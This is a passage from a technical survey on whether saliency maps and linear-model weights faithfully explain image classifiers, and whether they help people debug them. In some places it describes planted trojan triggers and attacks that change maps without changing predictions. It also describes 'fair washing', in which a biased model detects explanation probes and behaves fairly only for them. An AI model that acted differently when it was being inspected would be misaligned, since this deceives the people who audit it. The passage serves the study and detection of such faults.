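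The network's design can affect the result of a randomisation test more than the saliency method does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed after randomisation, with higher scores for more change. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two are identical on that network. The scores are based on only 15 detections.

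### Tasks with a known answer

Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits so that they would know in advance which object a map should highlight. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. For the same picture, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

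They also placed two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included acorns and espressos, and the other from a group that included woks and baboons. Only the photograph from the first group determined the label. Both methods highlighted that photograph after the network was trained on this task. For a random network and a network not trained on this task, the maps covered both photographs.

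These results favour Guided Backpropagation, but the tasks are easy for a saliency method, which only has to find the right object, not the right pixels within it. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye. The known answer is right only if the network solved the task as intended, which is less certain for the paired photographs, where accuracy was about 77%.

### Deletion and insertion curves

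Researchers compare removal methods by their deletion and insertion scores, which are the average heights of two curves. The deletion curve tracks the model's output as the test removes pixels from the image, starting with the highest-scoring. The insertion curve tracks the output as the test restores pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image. A lower deletion score is better, as is a higher insertion score.

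For the four-pixel linear classifier, gradient times input ranks the pixels 2, 1, 3, 4, while the gradient ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4. Setting the pixels to black in these orders gives the following dog scores:

| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 437.9 | 137.6 | 53.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 127.1 |
| Gradient | 437.9 | 387.5 | 303.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 227.1 |

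Gradient times input also scores better on insertion, averaging 314.0 against 214.0 for the gradient. This is because the test removes pixels by making them black, and the products measure the effect of exactly that change. If the test instead darkened each pixel by one step, the gradient's order would do better, since its first pixel lowers the score by 2.1, compared with only 1.3 for the first pixel in the other order.

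Deletion and insertion can also disagree. In the two-dog example, either dog is enough to keep the model's score at 1. A map that ranks one dog first, the background second and the other dog last gets the best possible insertion result, because restoring one dog brings the model's score to 1 immediately. The same map gets a bad deletion result, because the second dog remains visible until the end.

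Both curves also depend on how a network responds to unnatural, partly blank images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

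### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They trained five networks for each setting and compared 18 saliency methods on three sets of photographs (ImageNet, birds and food). As controls, they removed either random pixels or those marked by an edge detector.

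Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal on every dataset and at every level, though all three had appeared to work without retraining. SmoothGrad was also worse than random, but two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad computes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 3 on half the copies and −3 on the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while both variants give it 9.

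*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed according to Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP. Grad-CAM did much better. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM's smooth maps may have helped, and smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved their results.

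Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested that suspicion. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the model, because the filter has no access to it. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant of the test.

This is likely because blurred maps remove connected areas. Song and colleagues removed pixels from bird photographs without using a map, either scattered at random or as one random rectangle. With half the pixels gone, retrained accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, which doesn't work when a whole part such as the head is missing. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' success may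 come from the shape of their maps.

ROAR also has a deeper problem, because it tests the map on a retrained network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose an image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the label is the colour of the first. If a model wrongly relies on the second pixel, a faithful map ranks that pixel highest. The map fails the test because, with the second pixel removed, the retrained network can still read the label from the first. A fixed map that always ranks the first pixel highest would pass, although it contains no information about the model. Song and colleagues use a version of this example to prove that a map can lose all information about the model and still get a better ROAR score.

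An experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining shows the same difficulty. They generated data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 as most important. Without retraining, removing those 12 quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone, which they count as the correct result. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and the original model could use the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four, so it did depend on them. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 were unnecessary for predicting the label, but this is a fact about the data rather than the original model.

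### Why the rankings differ

The tests give four different results for the same two methods:

| Test | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, ordinary photographs | Map changes | Map barely changes | Whether the map depends on learned weights |
| Yona and Greenfeld's tasks | Finds the right object | Finds the right object | Whether the map locates the object that determines the label |
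| Blurring the top regions | Worse | Better | How much the original network's output falls |
| ROAR | Worse than random | Worse than random | How much information is left for a new network |

A method that always outlined the main object would do well in the blurring test whenever the classifier relied on that object. It would fail the randomisation test because it would outline the object even when the weights were random. A scattered map has an advantage under random weights and a disadvantage in ROAR. The tests without retraining are more relevant for checking whether a particular classifier uses a particular region, provided the replacement for that region resembles the images the network was trained on.

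### Changing the map but not the prediction

Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that attackers can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the model's prediction. Gradients are vulnerable because a function's slope can change a lot while its value changes little. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a class score changes the score by at most 0.01 but can change the gradient by up to 10.

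Integrated Gradients averages out most of this kind of ripple, but it depends on the model's scores for black and dimmed images, which a developer could alter without affecting predictions for real photographs. LIME and SHAP have a similar weakness because they run the model on artificial inputs. A developer could build a biased model that detects these inputs and gives unbiased outputs only for them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP are open to this kind of "fair washing".

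A map can also change without any attack. Suppose the four-pixel linear classifier stores brightness as −128 to 127 instead of 0 to 255, and its bias rises from 3.2 to 630.4 to compensate. Every image keeps the same score and gradient, but gradient times input for the third pixel goes from 50.4 to −218.4. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a test by Kindermans and colleagues that requires the map to stay the same when a change to the input makes no difference to the model. Integrated Gradients passes in this example if the baseline is still a black image, now stored as −128.

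### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

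Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the four-pixel linear classifier, the top two pixels are 3 and 1 by gradient and 2 and 1 by gradient times input, so feature agreement is one half for k = 2 and zero for k = 1. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data.

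They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Some disagreement is harmless, because methods such as occlusion and Shapley values measure different things. But the people in the study did not choose methods based on what they needed to measure. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement would still be weak evidence that the explanations are right.

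### What a complete attribution can't tell

Completeness itself can mislead someone who wants to know what happens if an input changes slightly. Take two models with one input t:

f(t) = t and g(t) = 4t − 3t²

Both models output 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at the input t = 1. Since t is the only input, a complete method must assign it the whole difference, so t gets an attribution of 1 in both models. If t rises to 1.1, the output of f rises to 1.1, but the output of g falls to 0.77. The slope at t = 1 is 1 for f and −2 for g, so the gradient distinguishes the models, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP with this baseline do not. If t were an applicant's savings and the output a loan score, savings would get the same attribution in both models, but saving slightly more would raise the score under f and lower it under g.

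In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem applies generally to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

The proof works because a model's behaviour near an input doesn't limit its behaviour far away. With one feature and a baseline of 0, the attribution at t = 1 is f(1) − f(0). We can leave the function unchanged around 1 and change it further away to give f(0) any value we like. So for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. The argument requires a flexible class of models, such as ReLU networks but not linear models, and a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest.

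Suppose a user tries to tell from the attribution whether raising a feature increases or decreases the output. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of a correct answer for increasing models, and the sensitivity the same for decreasing ones. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "increasing" gives 1 and 0. No rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee anything better. The same limit applies to testing whether the model ignores a feature, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

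A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the methods fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, which is a harsh test because people usually read a map for regions and a single pixel may barely affect the output.

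The theorem doesn't show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) state in *The Attribution Impossibility*. It also doesn't invalidate attributions for their intended purpose, which is to divide the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For g, a single run at t = 1.1 shows that the output falls.

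To find out whether a classifier uses a watermark on an X-ray, one can change the watermark's pixels at random n times and check whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount ε. If the output never moves, this test never raises a false alarm. For one feature that varies over a range δ, in a model whose slope is at most L, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

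With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs in the worst case. Testing only whether removing the watermark changes the diagnosis takes one run per X-ray.

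### Rankings of correlated features

The theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns global rankings, which order features by their importance to a model across a whole dataset. They consider three requirements:

- Faithful: if a model relies more on one feature than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
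- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties. This is unrelated to attributions adding up to a total.

When two features are strongly correlated, a model can use either one. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies mostly on income, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

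Giving up any one requirement escapes the theorem. Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages the features' SHAP importances, and reports a tie where the average difference is too small to trust. To keep the risk of a reversed order at 5%, the number of models must be at least

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference in importance between the two features and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If the features are truly interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models can separate them, so a tie is the correct result. On artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the share of reversed pairs from between 16% and 19% to below 4%. The theorem also doesn't apply if the features are uncorrelated, or if training always produces the same model.

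An averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to produce and may not describe the model in use. A bank that must explain why its current model refused a loan needs that model's attributions, even if retraining would reverse their order. For such cases, Caraker and colleagues advise reporting the model's SHAP values alongside the averaged ranking, with a warning that the SHAP values are unstable.

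## Do saliency maps help people predict or debug a model?

A saliency map can be faithful to the model without helping the person looking at it. To test whether maps help, researchers give people a task, such as spotting a classifier's mistakes, and compare how well they do with and without maps. Maps have helped people learn that a model relies on an obvious cue in the background, but they have been much less helpful for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

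### Judging whether a prediction is right

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) asked 320 people to accept or reject the labels that the image network ResNet-34 gave to photographs. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a saliency map, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. Another group saw the main object highlighted by a detector that doesn't use the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

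ResNet-34 had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly. The researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to make it fail. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object, ignoring the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
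| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and neither kind of map differed significantly from the object detector. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and similar photographs made people significantly worse. Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The five with Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six with similar photographs 76.7%, but both groups were very small.

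Saliency maps look more helpful when the results are reweighted to match how often each kind of unaltered photograph occurs in ImageNet. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. But those heatmaps include the object detector's, so some of the gain may come from pointing people to the main object rather than from explaining the classifier.

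*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. In one, people saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map for the predicted species and said whether they believed the prediction. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

In a harder task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species, without the names, and tried to choose the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The task had no comparison group without maps, because people who saw neither maps nor names would have had no basis for choosing.

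*HIVE* also tested explanations that compare parts of an image with patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how the study presented these explanations, but most of its objections don't apply to the Grad-CAM results. In a user study for *EPIC* (2025), a newer method of this type, people also had trouble identifying wrong predictions.

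A higher trust rating is not necessarily an improvement, because people who saw maps in *HIVE* also trusted most of the wrong predictions. This is a reason for caution about studies that measure trust. For example, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate gradient maps partly by whether the map made them trust the classification.

People's misreading of saliency maps is only part of the problem. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used software to look for signs of error in the maps, and found that these signs added almost nothing to the model's own confidence as a way to flag errors.

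The way a map is drawn also affects how people judge it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found this in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* by showing people Grad-CAM maps as solid masks, contour lines or heatmaps and asking whether each map matched the object in the photograph. People were more forgiving of maps that spilled over the object's edges than of maps that missed part of it.

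### Predicting what a model will answer

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps teach people how a model behaves. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps, since a map could reveal the answer. They did this twice more with new examples. A control group saw an older type of saliency map, which predicts which parts of an image attract people's attention.

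The 1,150 participants each worked on one of three pairs of classes. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to non-experts. The third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes, and half of its answers in the study were wrong. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds:

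| Map during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| What catches the eye | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves, while gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly with leaves. No method helped with foxes.

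Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which parts of an image influence the model, but not which features of those parts matter. If a map highlights snow, the location is enough to explain the model's behaviour. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the model responds to their length, shape or colour. Consistent with this, the researchers found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, this correlation is based on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

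They also compared usefulness with the deletion score, a common test of faithfulness. Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that how well a map located the object was a poor predictor of whether people made the right decision.

### Which faults people notice

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The maps came from gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

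People firmly rejected models trained on wrong labels, models with a randomised top layer and models tested on breeds absent from their training data. Their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely cited the maps. The researchers note that people might rely more on maps for a task where they can't recognise a wrong label.

A model that relied on the background was harder to judge. Most people noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected. Its median rating was 2 with gradients or SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for a sound model, but with Integrated Gradients both models got 3. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, though some people still recommended the faulty model. The study had no group that saw only the predictions, so it can't show how much the maps contributed.

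### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether maps reveal shortcuts to someone who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data, for example by pasting a hospital's tag onto X-rays of children's hands from one age group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the class associated with the shortcut, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

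A gradient map that highlights the tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. On X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's gradient maps highlighted it, with an average similarity of 0.65 to a map marking only the tag (1 means identical). But the sound model's maps scored 0.56, even though that model did not rely on the tag. On dog photographs, the sound model's gradient maps scored higher than the faulty model's, at 0.76 against 0.71.

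A saliency map cannot highlight a tag in an X-ray that has none. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows the same problem with a coloured or patterned patch that served as a shortcut in training. When a misclassified test image lacked the patch, Grad-CAM could not reveal the shortcut. Finding such a shortcut requires looking at the training data. The 2022 study also planted a blurred background as a shortcut. The blur had no clear outline, and the maps did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

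The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, and warned half of the groups about possible shortcuts. People who saw no explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, whether or not they had been warned, so the maps lowered their confidence but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it received both the warning and explanations from TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a class.

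### Planted triggers and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans, hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an image classifier. For example, adding a smiley face to almost any photograph made the classifier label it "bullfrog". They then applied 16 saliency methods to 100 photographs containing triggers and measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's position.

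Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which ignores the network. Gradients, LIME and a few other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. This is a poor result, because the test gave the methods photographs that already contained the trigger, which someone searching for an unknown trojan would not have.

However, the comparison is harsh on some maps because the correct answer was a filled-in patch, which suits the solid blocks that occlusion produces. A map that traced only the outline of the smiley face would score poorly, although a person could easily recognise the trigger from it. No people took part in this test. The paper's survey of 1,000 people used images generated to reveal the triggers, not saliency maps.

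### The horse classifier and other successes

Maps have also exposed faults that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two accurate classifiers on a standard set of photographs. For a picture of a horse, the LRP map of a deep network highlighted the horse and rider. The map of an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, instead highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source.

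About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the dataset's creators had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and many of the horse pictures there had a copyright mark. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing images. Cutting off the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

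The deep network had a shortcut too, but the researchers missed it when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. They found it with SpRAy, a method that groups similar maps for a person to inspect. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the image borders, where software had added padding to make the images square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

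*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds statistical tests. It divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between models across a whole dataset.

In the husky, horse and aeroplane cases, the cue was separate from the animal or object, so people could tell from its location that something was wrong. The cue also appeared in many of the images they inspected. The fox task, the blurred background and the X-rays without tags each lacked at least one of these conditions. For the horses and aeroplanes, the researchers also changed the cue and ran the model again, which tests whether the model actually relies on it.

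### Why dog, or why dog and not cat?

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a map is useful only as an answer to a stated question. The paper distinguishes questions in two ways. First, a question can be pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Second, it can concern a single class, such as huskies, or a group, such as dogs.

Suppose the fur in a photograph adds 3 to both the dog score and the cat score, and the floppy ears add 2 to only the dog score. If nothing else contributes, the scores are 5 for dog and 3 for cat.

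| | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Why dog? | 3 | 2 |
| Why dog and not cat? | 0 | 2 |

Both rows are correct, but the first would mislead someone who wants to know why the model didn't answer "cat". Ordinary deletion tests have the same limitation because they track only one class. Removing the fur lowers the dog score more than removing the ears does, so a deletion test on the dog score favours a map that ranks the fur first.

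Elisha and colleagues therefore propose tests that match the question being asked. For a contrastive map, they black out the most important pixels in steps of 10% and track the difference between the two classes' probabilities. In the example, the probability of dog starts 0.76 higher than that of cat. Blacking out the fur doesn't change this difference, but blacking out the ears reduces it to zero.

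These tests measure faithfulness and don't involve people, so they can't show whether contrastive maps would help anyone predict or debug a model. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) does test people. It shows 200 participants heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and asks which object the model is focusing on, but that task concerns only location. For the two foxes, even a contrastive map might highlight the ears without showing what about them matters.

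## What do the weights of a linear model or a first layer show?

Weights are easiest to interpret where they multiply the input directly, as in a linear classifier or the first layer of a deep network. Each weight corresponds to one colour value of one pixel, or to one word, so we can display the weights as a picture or a list. They show which inputs raise or lower the output, but even in a linear model they can be misleading about which inputs contain the relevant information.

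### Templates and word coefficients

A linear classifier for handwritten digits has 784 weights for each digit, one per pixel of a 28 by 28 image. Arranged in the same grid, the weights form a template. The template for "0" usually has positive weights in a ring and negative weights in the middle, where ink is evidence against a zero. A 3 by 3 version could have weights of 1 around the edge and −2 in the centre. If ink counts as 1 and background as 0, a ring scores 8, a filled square 6 and a vertical stroke through the middle 0.

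A linear model uses the same template for every example of a class, so the template can end up not resembling any example in the data. In Stanford CS231n's course notes, for instance, the template for "horse" has two heads because some horses in the training photographs face left and others face right.

For text, the simplest linear model is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each word occurs, ignores word order and has one coefficient per word. Suppose the coefficients for a positive review are 1.5 for "good", −1.5 for "bad", −0.5 for "not" and 0 for "a" and "film". Then "not a good film" scores 1.0 and "not bad" scores −2.0, so the classifier gets both wrong. The coefficients show that "not" lowers the score by 0.5 whatever word follows it, which explains both errors.

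### First-layer filters

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) points out that a linear digit classifier is also a convolutional network whose filters are as large as the image. Ordinary first-layer filters are smaller. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has 96, each 11 by 11 pixels. Each filter has a red, green and blue weight at every position, so it can be displayed as a small colour picture. Many look like edges or stripes at different orientations, and others look like blobs of colour.

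An edge filter compares neighbouring areas. A three-by-three filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 on a uniform patch and 3 on a patch with a black left column (0) and two white columns (1).

Olshausen and Field had obtained similar edges in 1996 without labels. Their sparse coding method learns a set of small pictures and can rebuild any patch of a natural photograph by adding up only a few of them. The learned pictures resembled the preferred stimuli of cells in the visual cortex. The absence of labels suggests that edge filters reflect the structure of photographs more than the classes a network has to recognise.

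Vision transformers have a comparable first layer, the patch embedding. It multiplies the 768 colour values of a 16 by 16 patch by a learned matrix, which is the same as applying filters of that size in steps of 16 pixels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, showed the principal components of these filters, the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. The components looked like plausible building blocks for the fine detail in a patch. Single filters are less informative here, because no ReLU follows the embedding and later layers can easily use mixtures of filters.

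### Redesigning a network after looking at its filters

Zeiler and Fergus used pictures of filters to find faults in a network. During training, they saw a few first-layer filters dominate the rest, so they scaled down any filter whose weights grew too large. In AlexNet's first layer, they found "dead" filters without a distinct pattern. Most of the others responded to very fine or very coarse detail, and few responded to detail in between.

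DeconvNet pictures of the second layer also showed aliasing, in which fine patterns appear as false coarse ones. Zeiler and Fergus traced this to the first layer's stride of 4, meaning it applies its filters only at every fourth pixel. At that spacing, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels look the same as stripes that repeat every 20, but a stride of 2 keeps them distinct.

They reduced the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinctive, and fewer were dead. The share of validation images whose correct label was not among the network's top five predictions fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. However, the new network also had more connections in its third to fifth layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the first layer.

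### Why a large weight may carry no signal

Brain researchers often train linear classifiers to tell from a brain recording what a person is doing, such as imagining a movement of the left or right hand. They commonly took large weights as a sign of which brain regions were involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that this can be wrong, and warned that a surgeon who relied on the weights might cut in the wrong place.

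In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second channel records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best weights for recovering s are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second channel gets a weight equal in magnitude to the first channel's, although it carries none of the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

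A channel that is uninformative on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two channels have correlated noise, but only the first channel's average differs between the two classes. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

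*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical example in which a blood marker indicates a disease. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good model uses the patient's sex to subtract the normal level from the measured one. A doctor who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease.

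The same can happen with words. Long reviews contain more of every word, so a classifier might give "the" a negative coefficient to adjust its count of "great" for the length of the review. The coefficient would not mean that negative reviews use "the" more often.

The weights still describe the model correctly. If x₂ rises by 1 and x₁ stays the same, the output falls by 1, and a faithful gradient map has to show this. But a nonzero weight on x₂ does not imply that x₂ contains the signal.

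### Turning weights into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weights w a filter, because they extract the signal, and derive from them a pattern a, which shows where the signal appears in the inputs:

a = Cov(x) w / Var(w · x)

Cov(x) is the table of covariances between the inputs, and Var(w · x) is the variance of the model's output. Each entry of a is the average change in one input when the output rises by 1.

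In the two-channel example, suppose s and d are independent, with variances of 2 and 4. Then x₁ has a variance of 6, x₂ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying by the weights gives

Cov(x) w = (6 × 1 + 4 × (−1), 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) = (2, 0)

The output is s, with a variance of 2, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets, each with 64 channels and a known true pattern. The raw weights of three classifiers correlated with that pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, and the corrected weights at 0.96 to 0.99. The team also analysed real recordings from scalp electrodes, where a single source in the brain should produce a smooth pattern. For the five components they examined, the best-fitting single source matched the corrected weights at 0.96 to 0.98 but the raw weights at only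 0.27 to 0.56.

The pattern may contain little information about the model, however. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, Cov(x) w is the covariance of each input with the label, which can be computed without training a model. In the simulation, that covariance recovered the true pattern as well as the corrected weights did. An input that contains the signal also gets a non-zero entry in the pattern even if its weight is zero. Patterns therefore help locate information in the data, but weights are needed to see which inputs a linear model uses.

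Researchers face the same choice when they train linear probes on the activations of language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared weights and patterns for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The patterns almost exactly matched the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and they changed less than the weights when the probes were retrained on different questions.

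According to *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a common method of steering a language model adds this difference of averages to its activations. So the best direction for reading a concept from a model can differ from the direction used to steer the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains that sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction, with the encoder's weights acting as filters and the decoder's weights as patterns.

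### Scaling, correlated inputs and regularisation

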